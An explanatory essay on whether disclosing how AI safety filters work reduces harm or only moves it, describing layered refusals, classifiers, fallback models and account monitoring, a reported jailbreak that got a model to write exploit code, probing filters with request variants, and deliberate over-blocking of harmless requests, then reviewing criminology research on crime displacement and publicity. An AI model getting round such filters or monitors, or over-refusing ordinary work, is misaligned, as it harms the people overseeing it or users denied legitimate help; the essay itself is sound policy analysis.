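# Does disclosing how AI safety filters work reduce harm or displace it?

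## What is an AI safety filter, and what can be disclosed about it?

An AI safety filter is any automated layer that blocks, reroutes or weakens an AI system's response to a request its operator considers harmful. Companies such as Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of the GPT models) filter their products because the same skill lets a model repair or exploit a security hole. The strictest filters of 2026 are meant to stop models from helping with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

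A company that runs a filter also has to decide what to disclose about it. Users who know what it blocks can plan their work, complain about its mistakes and judge whether to trust it. Researchers who know how it works can look for its weak points before criminals do. But the same knowledge may help somebody get past the filter, or lead them to take the request to a system with a weaker one. Two older debates bear on AI filters. Criminologists have long asked whether locks, cameras and patrols prevent crime or move it elsewhere, and computer security specialists have long disagreed about whether hiding how a defence works makes it stronger.

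### One request, several layers

A programmer might upload her company's source code to a chat model, ask it to find the security flaws, and then ask for a working program that exploits the worst one. She may be testing her own product, but an intruder who had stolen the code would type the same words.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers train a model to turn down certain requests, so the refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise write the answer. Training alone does not stop every attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with every other safeguard off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model's filters were meant to block. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to beat older models, so these figures are a poor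 guide to refusal rates in everyday use.

The next part of the filter is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that label a request or a response as allowed or not. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the output while a second check runs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its classifiers check files, web search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so the programmer's uploaded code could trigger a block that her question would not.

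What happens then depends on the company and the product. OpenAI's monitor blocks the response. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a fallback for most cases, in which a less capable model, then Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that software developers who use it through the programming interface get a refusal with a category attached by default, rather than an automatic fallback. Even when a fallback works, the user can get a worse answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Those were different tasks, so part of the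 gap may come from their difficulty.

The last layer works after the answer has gone out. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one review method, in which a short added instruction has the model rate the safety of the conversation it has just had. The ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is with another classifier, so harm that both overlooked does not count as a miss.

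OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who may restrict or ban them. Riskier accounts also get a model with a stricter refusal boundary, while vetted security workers get one with a looser boundary. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, Astra completed 92% of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. The programmer and the intruder can therefore send identical words and get different answers, and OpenAI has no single refusal boundary to publish.

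### Mistakes and the safety margin

A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a missed case. In a simple model, the classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks those that score t or more, where t is a threshold the developer chooses. The share of missed cases is the probability that a harmful request scores below t, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a harmless one scores t or more. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in score because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Lowering t therefore catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

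Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold for blocking. The filter therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, but fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of probably harmless requests a safety margin. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Mistaken blocks affect many people because nearly everyone who asks is harmless. As an invented example, if 100 requests in a million were harmful and the false-positive rate were 1%, a filter that caught all 100 would also block 9,999 harmless requests, about 99% of everything it blocked. If a wider margin raised the rate to 2%, the filter would block twice as many harmless requests without catching any more harmful ones.

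In exchange, the margin makes some jailbreaks less harmful, because a narrow one may unlock only requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says the best-known bypass of Fable 5 was of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until July 1. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

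A better classifier can ease the trade-off because it separates harmful from harmless requests more cleanly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining on more careful rules cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content but gives no rate of missed cases, so an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from less caution. Figures for both kinds of error are rarer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1%. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving one threshold, but the errors shifted in the expected direction.

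### Four kinds of disclosure

Scope disclosure means saying which kinds of request a filter is meant to block and which to allow. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four groups. The classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits. They block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, and aim to allow benign work, such as debugging. The programmer could learn from this list, before typing anything, that her second request would probably fail.

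Notice means telling a user, at the time, that a filter has acted. In the Claude apps, users see a message that the model has switched and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it.

Design disclosure means publishing how the filter is built, in more or less detail. OpenAI's description of its two tiers is a modest example. A company disclosing the most would release the code, training data, thresholds or weights, but most stop well short of that. OpenAI presents its public account as a summary of an internal report and leaves out details that attackers might use. Anthropic says its biology classifier learns from a "constitution", a collection of written rules, but does not publish them.

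Flaw disclosure means reporting or publishing a weakness. Researchers can report Fable 5 jailbreaks to Anthropic privately through HackerOne, a service that handles security reports. Publication can be partial. For example, Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass describes what the technique achieved but not how to repeat it.

A company can make any of these disclosures without the others, but one can reveal some of what another would. Somebody can probe a filter by sending hundreds of variants of a request and recording which ones bring up a notice, and may learn something about its design that the company never published. Anthropic evidently worries about this. It charges for some requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

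Disclosures also differ in whom they reach. The list of cyber uses is open to everyone. Vetted users have looser limits, which they learn by working within them. Outside testers may learn more. OpenAI gave four private firms a test interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks. That fits the idea that knowing a design helps people find its flaws, although the in-house testers also had a huge amount of computing power.

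Companies can also disclose information about their filters to governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing access for CAISI and its British counterpart. This testing is cooperative, and a regulator with legal powers might ask for more. Anthropic keeps some material internal. It redacts its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, and gives the full text to its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

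Public argument tends to call all of this "transparency". Anthropic's first system card for Fable 5 disclosed the scope and some of the design of one safeguard but said that users would not see it act. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to the lack of notice. Fortune (2026) reported the company's apology and linked the episode to earlier complaints that Anthropic had quietly changed a coding tool. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promises to be transparent about "what risks remain", which concerns test results. Anthropic also asks for a "transparent process" around AI releases, meaning the government's process. Because one word covers all of these, a company can answer a demand for notice with a longer system card, and an opponent of notice can win the argument by describing the dangers of publishing thresholds.

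### Less harm, or harm somewhere else

Displacement is the movement of harm to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender after one opportunity is gone. Criminologists have classified its types and developed ways to measure it. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite effect, a fall in harm beyond the places, times or targets that a preventive measure covered. A single measure can have both effects at once.

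A disclosure about an AI filter reduces harm if it lowers total harm across all systems compared with secrecy, and displaces harm if it only changes where and how the harm is done. "All systems" includes every substitute, meaning any other model, tool or source that a blocked user can turn to for the same help. Open-weight models are one such substitute, since anyone can download their parameters and remove their safeguards. A disclosure can also raise total harm if it teaches more people to get past the filter than it deters.

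The effect of a filter is easy to confuse with the effect of disclosing it. The filter's effect is the difference between a system with no filter and one with a filter that its operator does not disclose. The effect of disclosure is the difference between that undisclosed filter and the same filter with a disclosure added. The invented figures below count the harmful acts that one group of malicious users completes.

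| Situation | On the filtered system | Through substitutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Filter, kept quiet | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Filter disclosed, harm only moves | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Filter disclosed, harm falls | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Filter disclosed, harm rises | 45 | 35 | 80 |

In the second row, the filter has pushed 40 acts elsewhere but still prevented 30. If the company then publishes a list of blocked topics and a journalist finds 50 acts on open-weight models, it would be wrong to blame the list for all 50, because 40 had moved before it was published. The company's dashboard would also be misleading, because it covers only the first column, where the third and fourth rows look the same.

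An undisclosed filter is an awkward baseline for judging disclosure, because a user who gets a refusal or an error knows that something blocked the request, whatever the company has published. The only exception is a filter that weakens answers without notifying users, as an early Fable 5 safeguard did.

A company can also change its filter after disclosing something about it. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. If that is right, a disclosure could leave total harm unchanged but still cause harmless users considerable trouble, which a count of harm alone would not include.

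Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks covers part of the wider comparison. It scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. In one worked example, a jailbreak leads a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale also gives a higher score to a technique that is already public, so publishing a jailbreak raises its score. It doesn't count what other developers might learn from the publication and fix in their own systems, which the wider comparison should include.

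## Does crime move elsewhere when one target is protected?

Criminologists have made hundreds of observations of whether crime moved elsewhere after the police or a property owner blocked one opportunity for it. Most reviews conclude that crime moves in a minority of cases, and that less crime usually moves than is prevented. But most of this evidence concerns nearby streets, and the results of the largest experiment on policing and nearby streets suggest the opposite.

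### Six kinds of displacement

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies of measures to deter crime and found cases of all six kinds of displacement.

Movement to another place was by far the most common form of displacement. Twenty-eight studies reported it, and half of those involved surveillance schemes, mainly police patrols, after which offenders continued nearby. Offenders changed the time of their crimes when they thought a patrol was temporary. Targets changed in one scheme that marked residents' property, where burglaries of homes fell but burglaries of businesses rose. Pirates changed their methods after efforts to guard shipping increased. Offenders switched to other offences after one burglary-prevention scheme, when vehicle theft, bicycle theft, robbery and theft from people all rose. The only case of new offenders comes from the port of Rotterdam,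 where employees began helping cocaine traffickers after the port tightened its security.

One move can belong to several of these types. A burglar who switches from houses to shops on another street has changed both place and target, and a researcher who counts only house burglaries in the surrounding streets would miss the shop burglaries.

### A fixed drive or a choice

Whether to expect displacement depends on why people commit crimes. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes two explanations. One traces crime to lasting influences on a person, such as unemployment, lack of money or the values of a group. A new lock changes none of these, so on this view the burglar finds another house and the total number of burglaries stays the same.

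In rational choice theory, an offender weighs the reward of a crime against the effort and risk. A lock makes one house less attractive, and the burglar moves on only if the next house is still worth the effort and risk. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police forces from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a casual shoplifter who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket for the odd item after his local one installs new security.

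The criminologist Nick Tilley uses a thought experiment to argue that crime doesn't always move elsewhere. If everybody removed every lock and alarm, total crime would surely rise, so adding them must have reduced it. But this doesn't settle whether one more lock on one street would prevent a burglary or move it, because burglars could still target houses on the next street.

In interview research that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. But a burglar who gives up today may try again tomorrow, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

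The theory that the drive to offend is fixed is easier to test than rational choice theory. If the drive is fixed, protecting one target shouldn't reduce total crime, so any clear net reduction counts against the theory. Rational choice theory is compatible with no displacement, full displacement or anything in between, depending on what alternatives the offender has. Few researchers have tested it properly by specifying in advance which offenders have good alternatives and then checking whether those are the ones who move to other targets.

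Rational choice theory can explain diffusion of benefits, which is hard to explain if offenders have a fixed drive to commit crime. Offenders who hear about a new patrol seldom know exactly where it ends. They may overestimate the risk in the next street (criminologists call this deterrence) or decide that crime in the whole area is no longer worth the effort (discouragement). Both effects depend on what offenders believe, so publicity about a measure can matter as well as the measure itself.

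Crime may instead fall in nearby streets because the police have arrested the people who used to offend there. Bowers and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out. They reply that evaluations of locks, lights and other changes to the surroundings show a similar pattern, even though those measures don't involve arrests.

### How often researchers have found displacement

The most widely cited review of those evaluations is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). It started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place so that crime there takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. Of these, 102 contained some information on displacement or diffusion. They yielded 574 observations, because one evaluation might cover several areas or crimes. Two reviewers independently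 judged whether each observation was consistent with either effect, and found displacement in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the results down by type. Its categories add up to 572, two short of the full number.

| What changed | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
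| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The near tie in the bottom row depends heavily on the results for place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appears in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in only 52 (17%). Some of those rows rest on few observations, and the table has no row for new offenders. Still, the reassuring evidence of diffusion comes mostly from geography, and that makes it harder to apply to AI, where blocked users don't move between neighboring streets.

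The 26% figure is the share of observations in which the reviewers saw signs of displacement of any size, not the share of crime that moved. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented. In those, diffusion was more likely than spatial displacement, and when displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the amount of crime prevented.

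CREST's totals differ from those of Guerette and Bowers. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some, while 30 of the 33 (91%) that looked for diffusion found it. Part of the difference must come from the unit of counting, since a study that checks ten areas has ten chances to find displacement in at least one. CREST concludes that diffusion is the likelier effect, but 91% is probably too high. Researchers look for displacement because critics ask about it, and may mention diffusion mainly when they notice it. Among the 44 policing studies that Bowers and colleagues collected, 43% reported diffusion, 5% reported its absence, and most of the rest never examined it.

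### How much of the gain moves

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a measure in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient, that puts a size on the movement. It needs crime counts from three areas, before and after the measure. A is the treated area, B is a buffer where displaced crime would most likely turn up, and C is a control area that tracks the general trend. As Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give it, the formula is:

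WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Subscript 0 is the period before the measure, and subscript 1 is the period during or after it. The top of the fraction is the change in the buffer and the bottom is the change in the treated area, both relative to the control area.

Suppose crime falls from 200 to 140 in the treated area, rises from 100 to 110 in the buffer, and stays at 400 in the control area. Relative to the control area, crime in the buffer goes from 0.25 to 0.275, a change of +0.025, and crime in the treated area goes from 0.5 to 0.35, a change of −0.15. Dividing the buffer's change by the treated area's gives about −0.17. The intervention prevented 60 crimes in the treated area and 10 appeared in the buffer, so a sixth of the reduction was displaced and the net reduction was 50 crimes.

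When the treated area has improved, a quotient between −1 and 0 means partial displacement, and −1 means that displacement into the buffer cancels the treated area's entire gain. Below −1, the intervention has done more harm than good. A positive quotient means that the benefit has spread to the buffer (diffusion), and above 1 the buffer has benefited more than the treated area.

The quotient depends heavily on the control area. If crime there had fallen from 400 to 360, a general drop of 10%, crime would have fallen to 180 in the treated area and 90 in the buffer without the measure. The measure would then have prevented only 40 crimes, and the buffer would have had 20 more than expected. With the same counts in the treated area and the buffer, the quotient would be −0.5.

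The choice of buffer can also change the result. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing a ring of fixed width, because a river, a busy road or the edge of a gang's territory may stop offenders from crossing, and the count would then include crimes on the far side that weren't displaced. The quotient becomes unreliable when a measure has barely worked, because its denominator is then close to zero and a few extra crimes in the buffer can make the quotient very large.

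### Police crackdowns and the streets around them

Bowers and colleagues used a related statistic to study police work in small areas, such as extra patrols, crackdowns and projects that diagnose a local problem before acting on it. They calculated an odds ratio for each area. The ratio is the area's crime count before the policing times the control area's count after it, divided by the area's count after times the control area's count before. A score above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control area, and a score below 1 means that it rose. In the first invented example, the treated area scores 1.43 and the buffer 0.91.

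Bowers and colleagues found 44 suitable studies, 30 of them American, but only 16 had the counts needed for a combined estimate. Because some studies had several crimes or areas that could be used, the researchers calculated a best case and a worst case. In the best case, the average was 1.39 for treated areas and 1.14 for nearby ones, meaning crime was about 28% and 12% lower than expected from the control areas. In the worst case, the averages were 1.15 and 1.04, or about 13% and 4% lower, and the nearby figure could easily be due to chance.

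Even the worst-case estimate shows no average increase in nearby crime. But its 95% confidence interval (0.95 to 1.13) is consistent with an increase of about 5%, and a small percentage increase across a larger surrounding area could outweigh the reduction in the treated area. If a treated area had 100 crimes and its surroundings had 400, a 13% fall in the treated area would prevent 13 crimes, while a 5% rise in the surroundings would add 20.

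The results are more encouraging in the five better-designed studies, which chose treated areas at random. The averages were 1.34 for treated areas and 1.15 nearby, and the interval for the nearby figure just excludes 1. The type of policing may also matter. Adding officers reduced crime where they patrolled but left it unchanged nearby on average (1.00), while projects that set out to solve a specific problem averaged 1.07 nearby, a difference small enough to be chance.

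Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, found 43 studies of treated areas larger than a few streets and combined 20 of them. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, and there was no significant displacement or diffusion overall. A burglar who moves round the corner in a large area is probably still inside it, so the main result already includes his next burglary. However, none of the 43 studies assigned areas at random, so other causes could explain some of the fall.

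Most of these researchers reused evaluations designed to test whether a measure worked. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006) reports a study designed to measure displacement itself, which Weisburd and colleagues carried out in Jersey City, New Jersey, in the 1990s. They chose two places with a lot of street crime, one known for drugs and the other for prostitution, each next to an area with much less. Police intervened intensively in both places and left the neighbouring areas alone. Observers carried out more than 6,000 watches of 20 minutes each, and the researchers also interviewed offenders and spent time on the streets.

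Crime and disorder did not move into the neighbouring areas, which also benefited from the policing. Ratcliffe and Breen note that the downward trend for drug crime wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for disorder than for drugs. Offenders told the researchers they were reluctant to set up elsewhere. People who already sell drugs or sex on a street often treat it as their territory, and a newcomer may be in danger.

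Some of the people the police arrested had kept offending in the target areas but changed their methods to avoid detection. Weisburd and colleagues learned this only by asking them. The new methods were often more complicated, so these offenders may have committed fewer crimes. The study covered just two sites, so it can't establish how common any of this is, but it does explain what people did, which crime counts can't.

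### The Bogotá experiment

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Bogotá, Colombia. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment, run with the city government, that randomised which of 1,919 stretches of street with moderate to high crime would get extra policing or city services. For eight months, police patrolled 756 of them for an extra 77 minutes a day, on top of the usual 92. The city chose 201 for lighting repairs and clean-ups, including 75 that also got the extra patrols.

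In a dense city, the untreated streets in such an experiment may be close enough to receive displaced crime. Simply comparing treated and untreated streets would then make the programme look better than it was, because a robbery that moved would lower one count and raise the other. Blattman and colleagues therefore grouped untreated streets by their distance from treated ones. Crime within 250 metres of a treated street differed from crime further away, but looked similar across the groups beyond 250 metres, so they used those more distant streets for comparison. They could follow tens of thousands of streets because Bogotá records the location of every reported crime.

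On the treated streets, extra patrols cut reported crime by about 13% and city services cut it by about 18%. Neither result was statistically significant, and together they amount to only about 100 fewer crimes. Near the patrolled streets, crime rose by an average of 0.017 crimes per street over eight months. Across about 52,000 such streets, and including the smaller effect of city services, that adds up to an estimated 914 more crimes. The net result is an increase of about 813 crimes, or 2% of the city's reported crime.

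That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more. Taken literally, it would mean that nine crimes appeared nearby for each one prevented, which displacement alone could hardly produce. The estimate also depends on the method. When the researchers counted how many treated streets lay nearby, instead of only whether there was one, the estimated effects on total crime nearby turned slightly negative and were far from statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't show that patrols increase crime. It gives firmer evidence of a limit on how much they reduced it, since Blattman and colleagues say in the final version of the paper that they can rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%.

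Added up the same way, property crimes seem to have risen by 990 and violent crimes to have fallen by 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes is statistically significant by itself. The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is stronger, with about a 7% chance of seeing a gap this large if there were no real difference. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief stays motivated until he finds another opportunity, while a drunken fight prevented one night may never happen. They didn't measure motives, though, and the type of crime is a rough proxy for them.

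The result fits some other research outside the United States. Blattman and colleagues cite a study of Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased, and an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads.

The Bogotá results and the earlier reviews could both be right, because the average benefit to nearby areas in an earlier meta-analysis of intensive policing falls just inside the range that the Bogotá data allow. The policing may also have differed, since Bogotá's extra patrols made no more arrests than usual, while some crackdowns in the older studies may have taken offenders off the street. But the older studies are small, with a median of fewer than 30 treated places in each group, and Blattman and colleagues doubt that such studies can be as precise as reported. The average in the reviews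 may be correct for the places studied, but it is weak grounds for promising a city that its crime won't move.

### Why nearby streets aren't enough

Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know, so displacement should be most likely near the treated area and less likely farther away. Criminologists call this familiarity decay, and it gives researchers a reason to look nearby. However, many studies have looked only at very short distances. *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts the usual range at about 150 metres. Studies with that range would miss a thief who takes a bus to another shopping district.

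Widening the ring makes displaced crime harder to detect. Ten extra crimes stand out in an area that normally has 100, but in an area with 5,000 they are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Weisburd and Green (1995), in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, argued that conventional evaluations are badly suited to detecting displacement, partly because their designers have concentrated on detecting the main effect. Some researchers can also miss displacement because they check the surrounding area only after a crackdown has ended, when the offenders may already have returned.

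Police figures also miss many crimes. In a survey of about 24,000 people in Bogotá, only about 27% of the victims of ten common crimes had reported them. Blattman and colleagues found that people on treated streets were no more likely to say they would report a crime, so low reporting probably didn't bias their main comparison. The problem is worse when offenders switch from a visible crime to a hidden one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions internet fraud, which is hard to detect, and shoplifting, which shops seldom report. If a street robber switched to fraud, recorded robberies would fall, but the fraud might never be recorded.

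Rotterdam is the clearest example of crime changing its method without changing its location. After the port introduced physical and procedural security against smuggling, cocaine traffickers turned to people who could already get past it. Employees of port companies and government agencies skipped security checks, passed on information or handed over access cards. Traffickers were still smuggling the same drug through the same port, so a search of neighbouring ports would have found no displacement. The security may still have reduced the amount of cocaine getting through, but it also made insiders' access more valuable, and corruption among port staff is a new harm that should be counted in the total.

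### When displacement is most likely

Studies of displacement can also mistakenly report movement where there was none. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed it had moved to another drug market. A closer look showed that the other market was smaller and sold heroin, and that none of the former marijuana dealers were there. A marijuana dealer can't simply start selling heroin to the same customers, and details like this help explain why only some crime moves.

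The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three influences on whether crime moves elsewhere: the offender's motivation, their familiarity with other targets and methods, and the presence of other opportunities. A simple model combines them. Let v be what an offender gains from each substitute crime, c the effort and risk of committing it, and s the one-off effort of finding the new opportunity and learning to use it. An offender who expects to commit n such crimes will move if n(v − c) exceeds s.

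Suppose each substitute crime is worth 20 after subtracting its effort and risk, and the one-time effort of switching is equivalent to 100. Someone who would commit only two more crimes would gain 40 from them, so they would give up. A career criminal who expects to commit fifty would gain 1,000, so they would switch. If the effort of switching were only 10, both would switch. If the substitute crime were worth less than its effort and risk, neither would switch, however easy it was to find.

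In the model, n and v represent determination. People who need money for an addiction, or who live from crime, have a lasting reason to look for another opportunity. Most of the women at a London street market for prostitution had no such reason. After street closures and intensive policing there, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. They learned that many had done the work only because it was an easy way to earn money, and had given it up when it became harder. Mexican trafficking organisations, by contrast, had much more to lose by stopping.

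One crime is a close substitute for another if it offers a similar reward and requires similar skills. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no evidence that offenders had turned to robbing banks. Both crimes yield cash, but robbing a customer at a machine does little to prepare someone to rob a bank. By contrast, burglars who find one house locked can usually choose from many similar houses, and they have a further advantage if they already know those houses.

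Switching to a new target can involve travel, learning, delay and the danger of working on somebody else's territory. Even a highly motivated offender needs time to scout a new area, so crime falls for a while, and researchers who measure only a short period may mistake that drop for a permanent one. When switching takes almost no effort, as it may when a user can paste a blocked request into another AI model, it is worthwhile even for someone much less determined.

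CREST points out that displaced crimes may be fewer or less serious than the crimes prevented, in which case the measure was still worthwhile. But when switching targets is difficult, casual offenders give up first, and those with the strongest reasons carry on elsewhere. A measure can therefore displace only a small share of the crime it blocks and still leave the most committed offenders active.

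## Does publicising a preventive measure make it work better or worse?

Evaluations of displacement compare places that got a preventive measure with places that didn't. To isolate the effect of publicity, a researcher would need two similar places with the same measure and would have to inform offenders in only one. Hardly anyone has run that experiment. The available evidence comes from places where news of a measure spread before it was introduced, from schemes that advertised to different degrees, and from an anti-theft device that thieves could anticipate in one country but not in another.

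### Crime that falls too early

If burglary falls a month before new locks are fitted, the locks can't have caused the fall. In *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, Smith, Clarke and Pease (2002) called such an early fall an anticipatory benefit and searched published evaluations for examples. They found evaluations of measures at 211 sites, but only 52 had clear start dates and crime counts frequent enough to show when a fall began. In 22 of those 52, crime had fallen before the measure started.

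In Vancouver, crime in commuter car parks fell after bicycle patrols were announced but before they began. In the English town of Burnley, recorded crime began to fall a month before the first security camera was installed. Most of the decline came with the first few cameras, and the last three-quarters of the cameras brought only a trivial further drop.

Smith and colleagues list publicity as one of ten possible explanations for crime falling before a preventive measure officially starts. Police may start work early, or may have inflated earlier figures to win funding. Authorities also tend to choose an area after an unusually bad spell, when crime would probably have fallen anyway. Only seven of the 22 evaluations contained a plausible reason for the early fall, so the total of 22 is better evidence that early falls are common than that publicity causes them.

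Two cases come closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In the first, police in Stockton, in north-east England, used decoy cars to catch thieves and publicised them only later. Vehicle crime was slightly lower than in the rest of the police force's area while the decoys operated, and the gap widened when police used publicity without the decoys. Smith and colleagues don't conclude that publicity works better than police work, because news of the earlier arrests may have made the later publicity believable.

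The other case is a project in which residents marked their property so that police could identify it if somebody stole it. The criminologist Gloria Laycock, who evaluated the project, found that burglary fell and then slowly rose again. Halfway through the second year, newspapers and television reported the first year's success, and burglary fell almost to zero. The marking had been in place all along, so the news coverage is a plausible cause of the second fall. However, this was only one project, and her account is anecdotal.

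In both cases the publicity concerned a specific police activity in a specific place. General campaigns against crime have usually had little effect.

### Publicity in English burglary schemes

In *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) studied 21 government-funded projects to reduce burglary in northern England. Organisers publicised the projects through leaflets, posters, local radio appearances and community meetings, and some did much more of this than others.

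Schemes with formal publicity tended to reduce burglary more, with a correlation of 0.44. Bowers and Johnson tested many other features of the schemes and their areas, but only publicity had a statistically significant relationship to success. Testing many features makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance, so they also followed the schemes over 18 quarters, allowing for the trend in the wider policing area. Burglary fell when publicity increased or when more agencies joined a scheme, while spending per household had no significant relationship with burglary.

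Twelve of the 21 schemes ran a publicity campaign as a measure in its own right. These campaigns cost £17,900 on average, compared with £24,698 for the average measure. Four of the five most cost-effective schemes had one, but a random draw of five schemes would include about three with campaigns. Field researchers also rated the schemes with campaigns as better run on nearly every count. Good managers may both advertise more and prevent more burglaries, and no statistical adjustment in the report rules this out.

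Bowers and Johnson added 21 schemes from the Midlands and calculated the ratio of burglary in each of the 42 areas to burglary in the rest of its police force's area. The strongest result is that this ratio was significantly lower in the quarter before work began than its average over the previous seven quarters. The drop was about as large as the one they observed once the schemes were running. Counting this early drop as part of the effect increased the northern schemes' estimated number of prevented burglaries by more than half.

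The researchers considered other explanations. The ratio had been stable for seven quarters, so the dip wasn't just a return from a temporary peak, and it wasn't seasonal, because there was no similar dip a year earlier. Fieldworkers had recorded when the northern schemes fitted locks and did other work, which makes an unofficial early start unlikely there. But none of these checks rules out that local officers tried harder once they knew a scheme was coming.

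Bowers and Johnson advise organisers to publicise that prevention is under way without saying exactly where or when. That would deliberately create the uncertainty that can lead to diffusion of benefits.

### Warnings to people shopping for an attack

Police can aim online warnings at the people most likely to offend. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for terms related to booters. The adverts warned that the attacks were illegal.

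In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured attacks using a network of decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used to relay their traffic. During 2017, attacks had grown on both British addresses (a trend slope of 3.2) and American ones (5.3). While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1, almost flat. British growth resumed only after a spike in August, about two months after the campaign ended.

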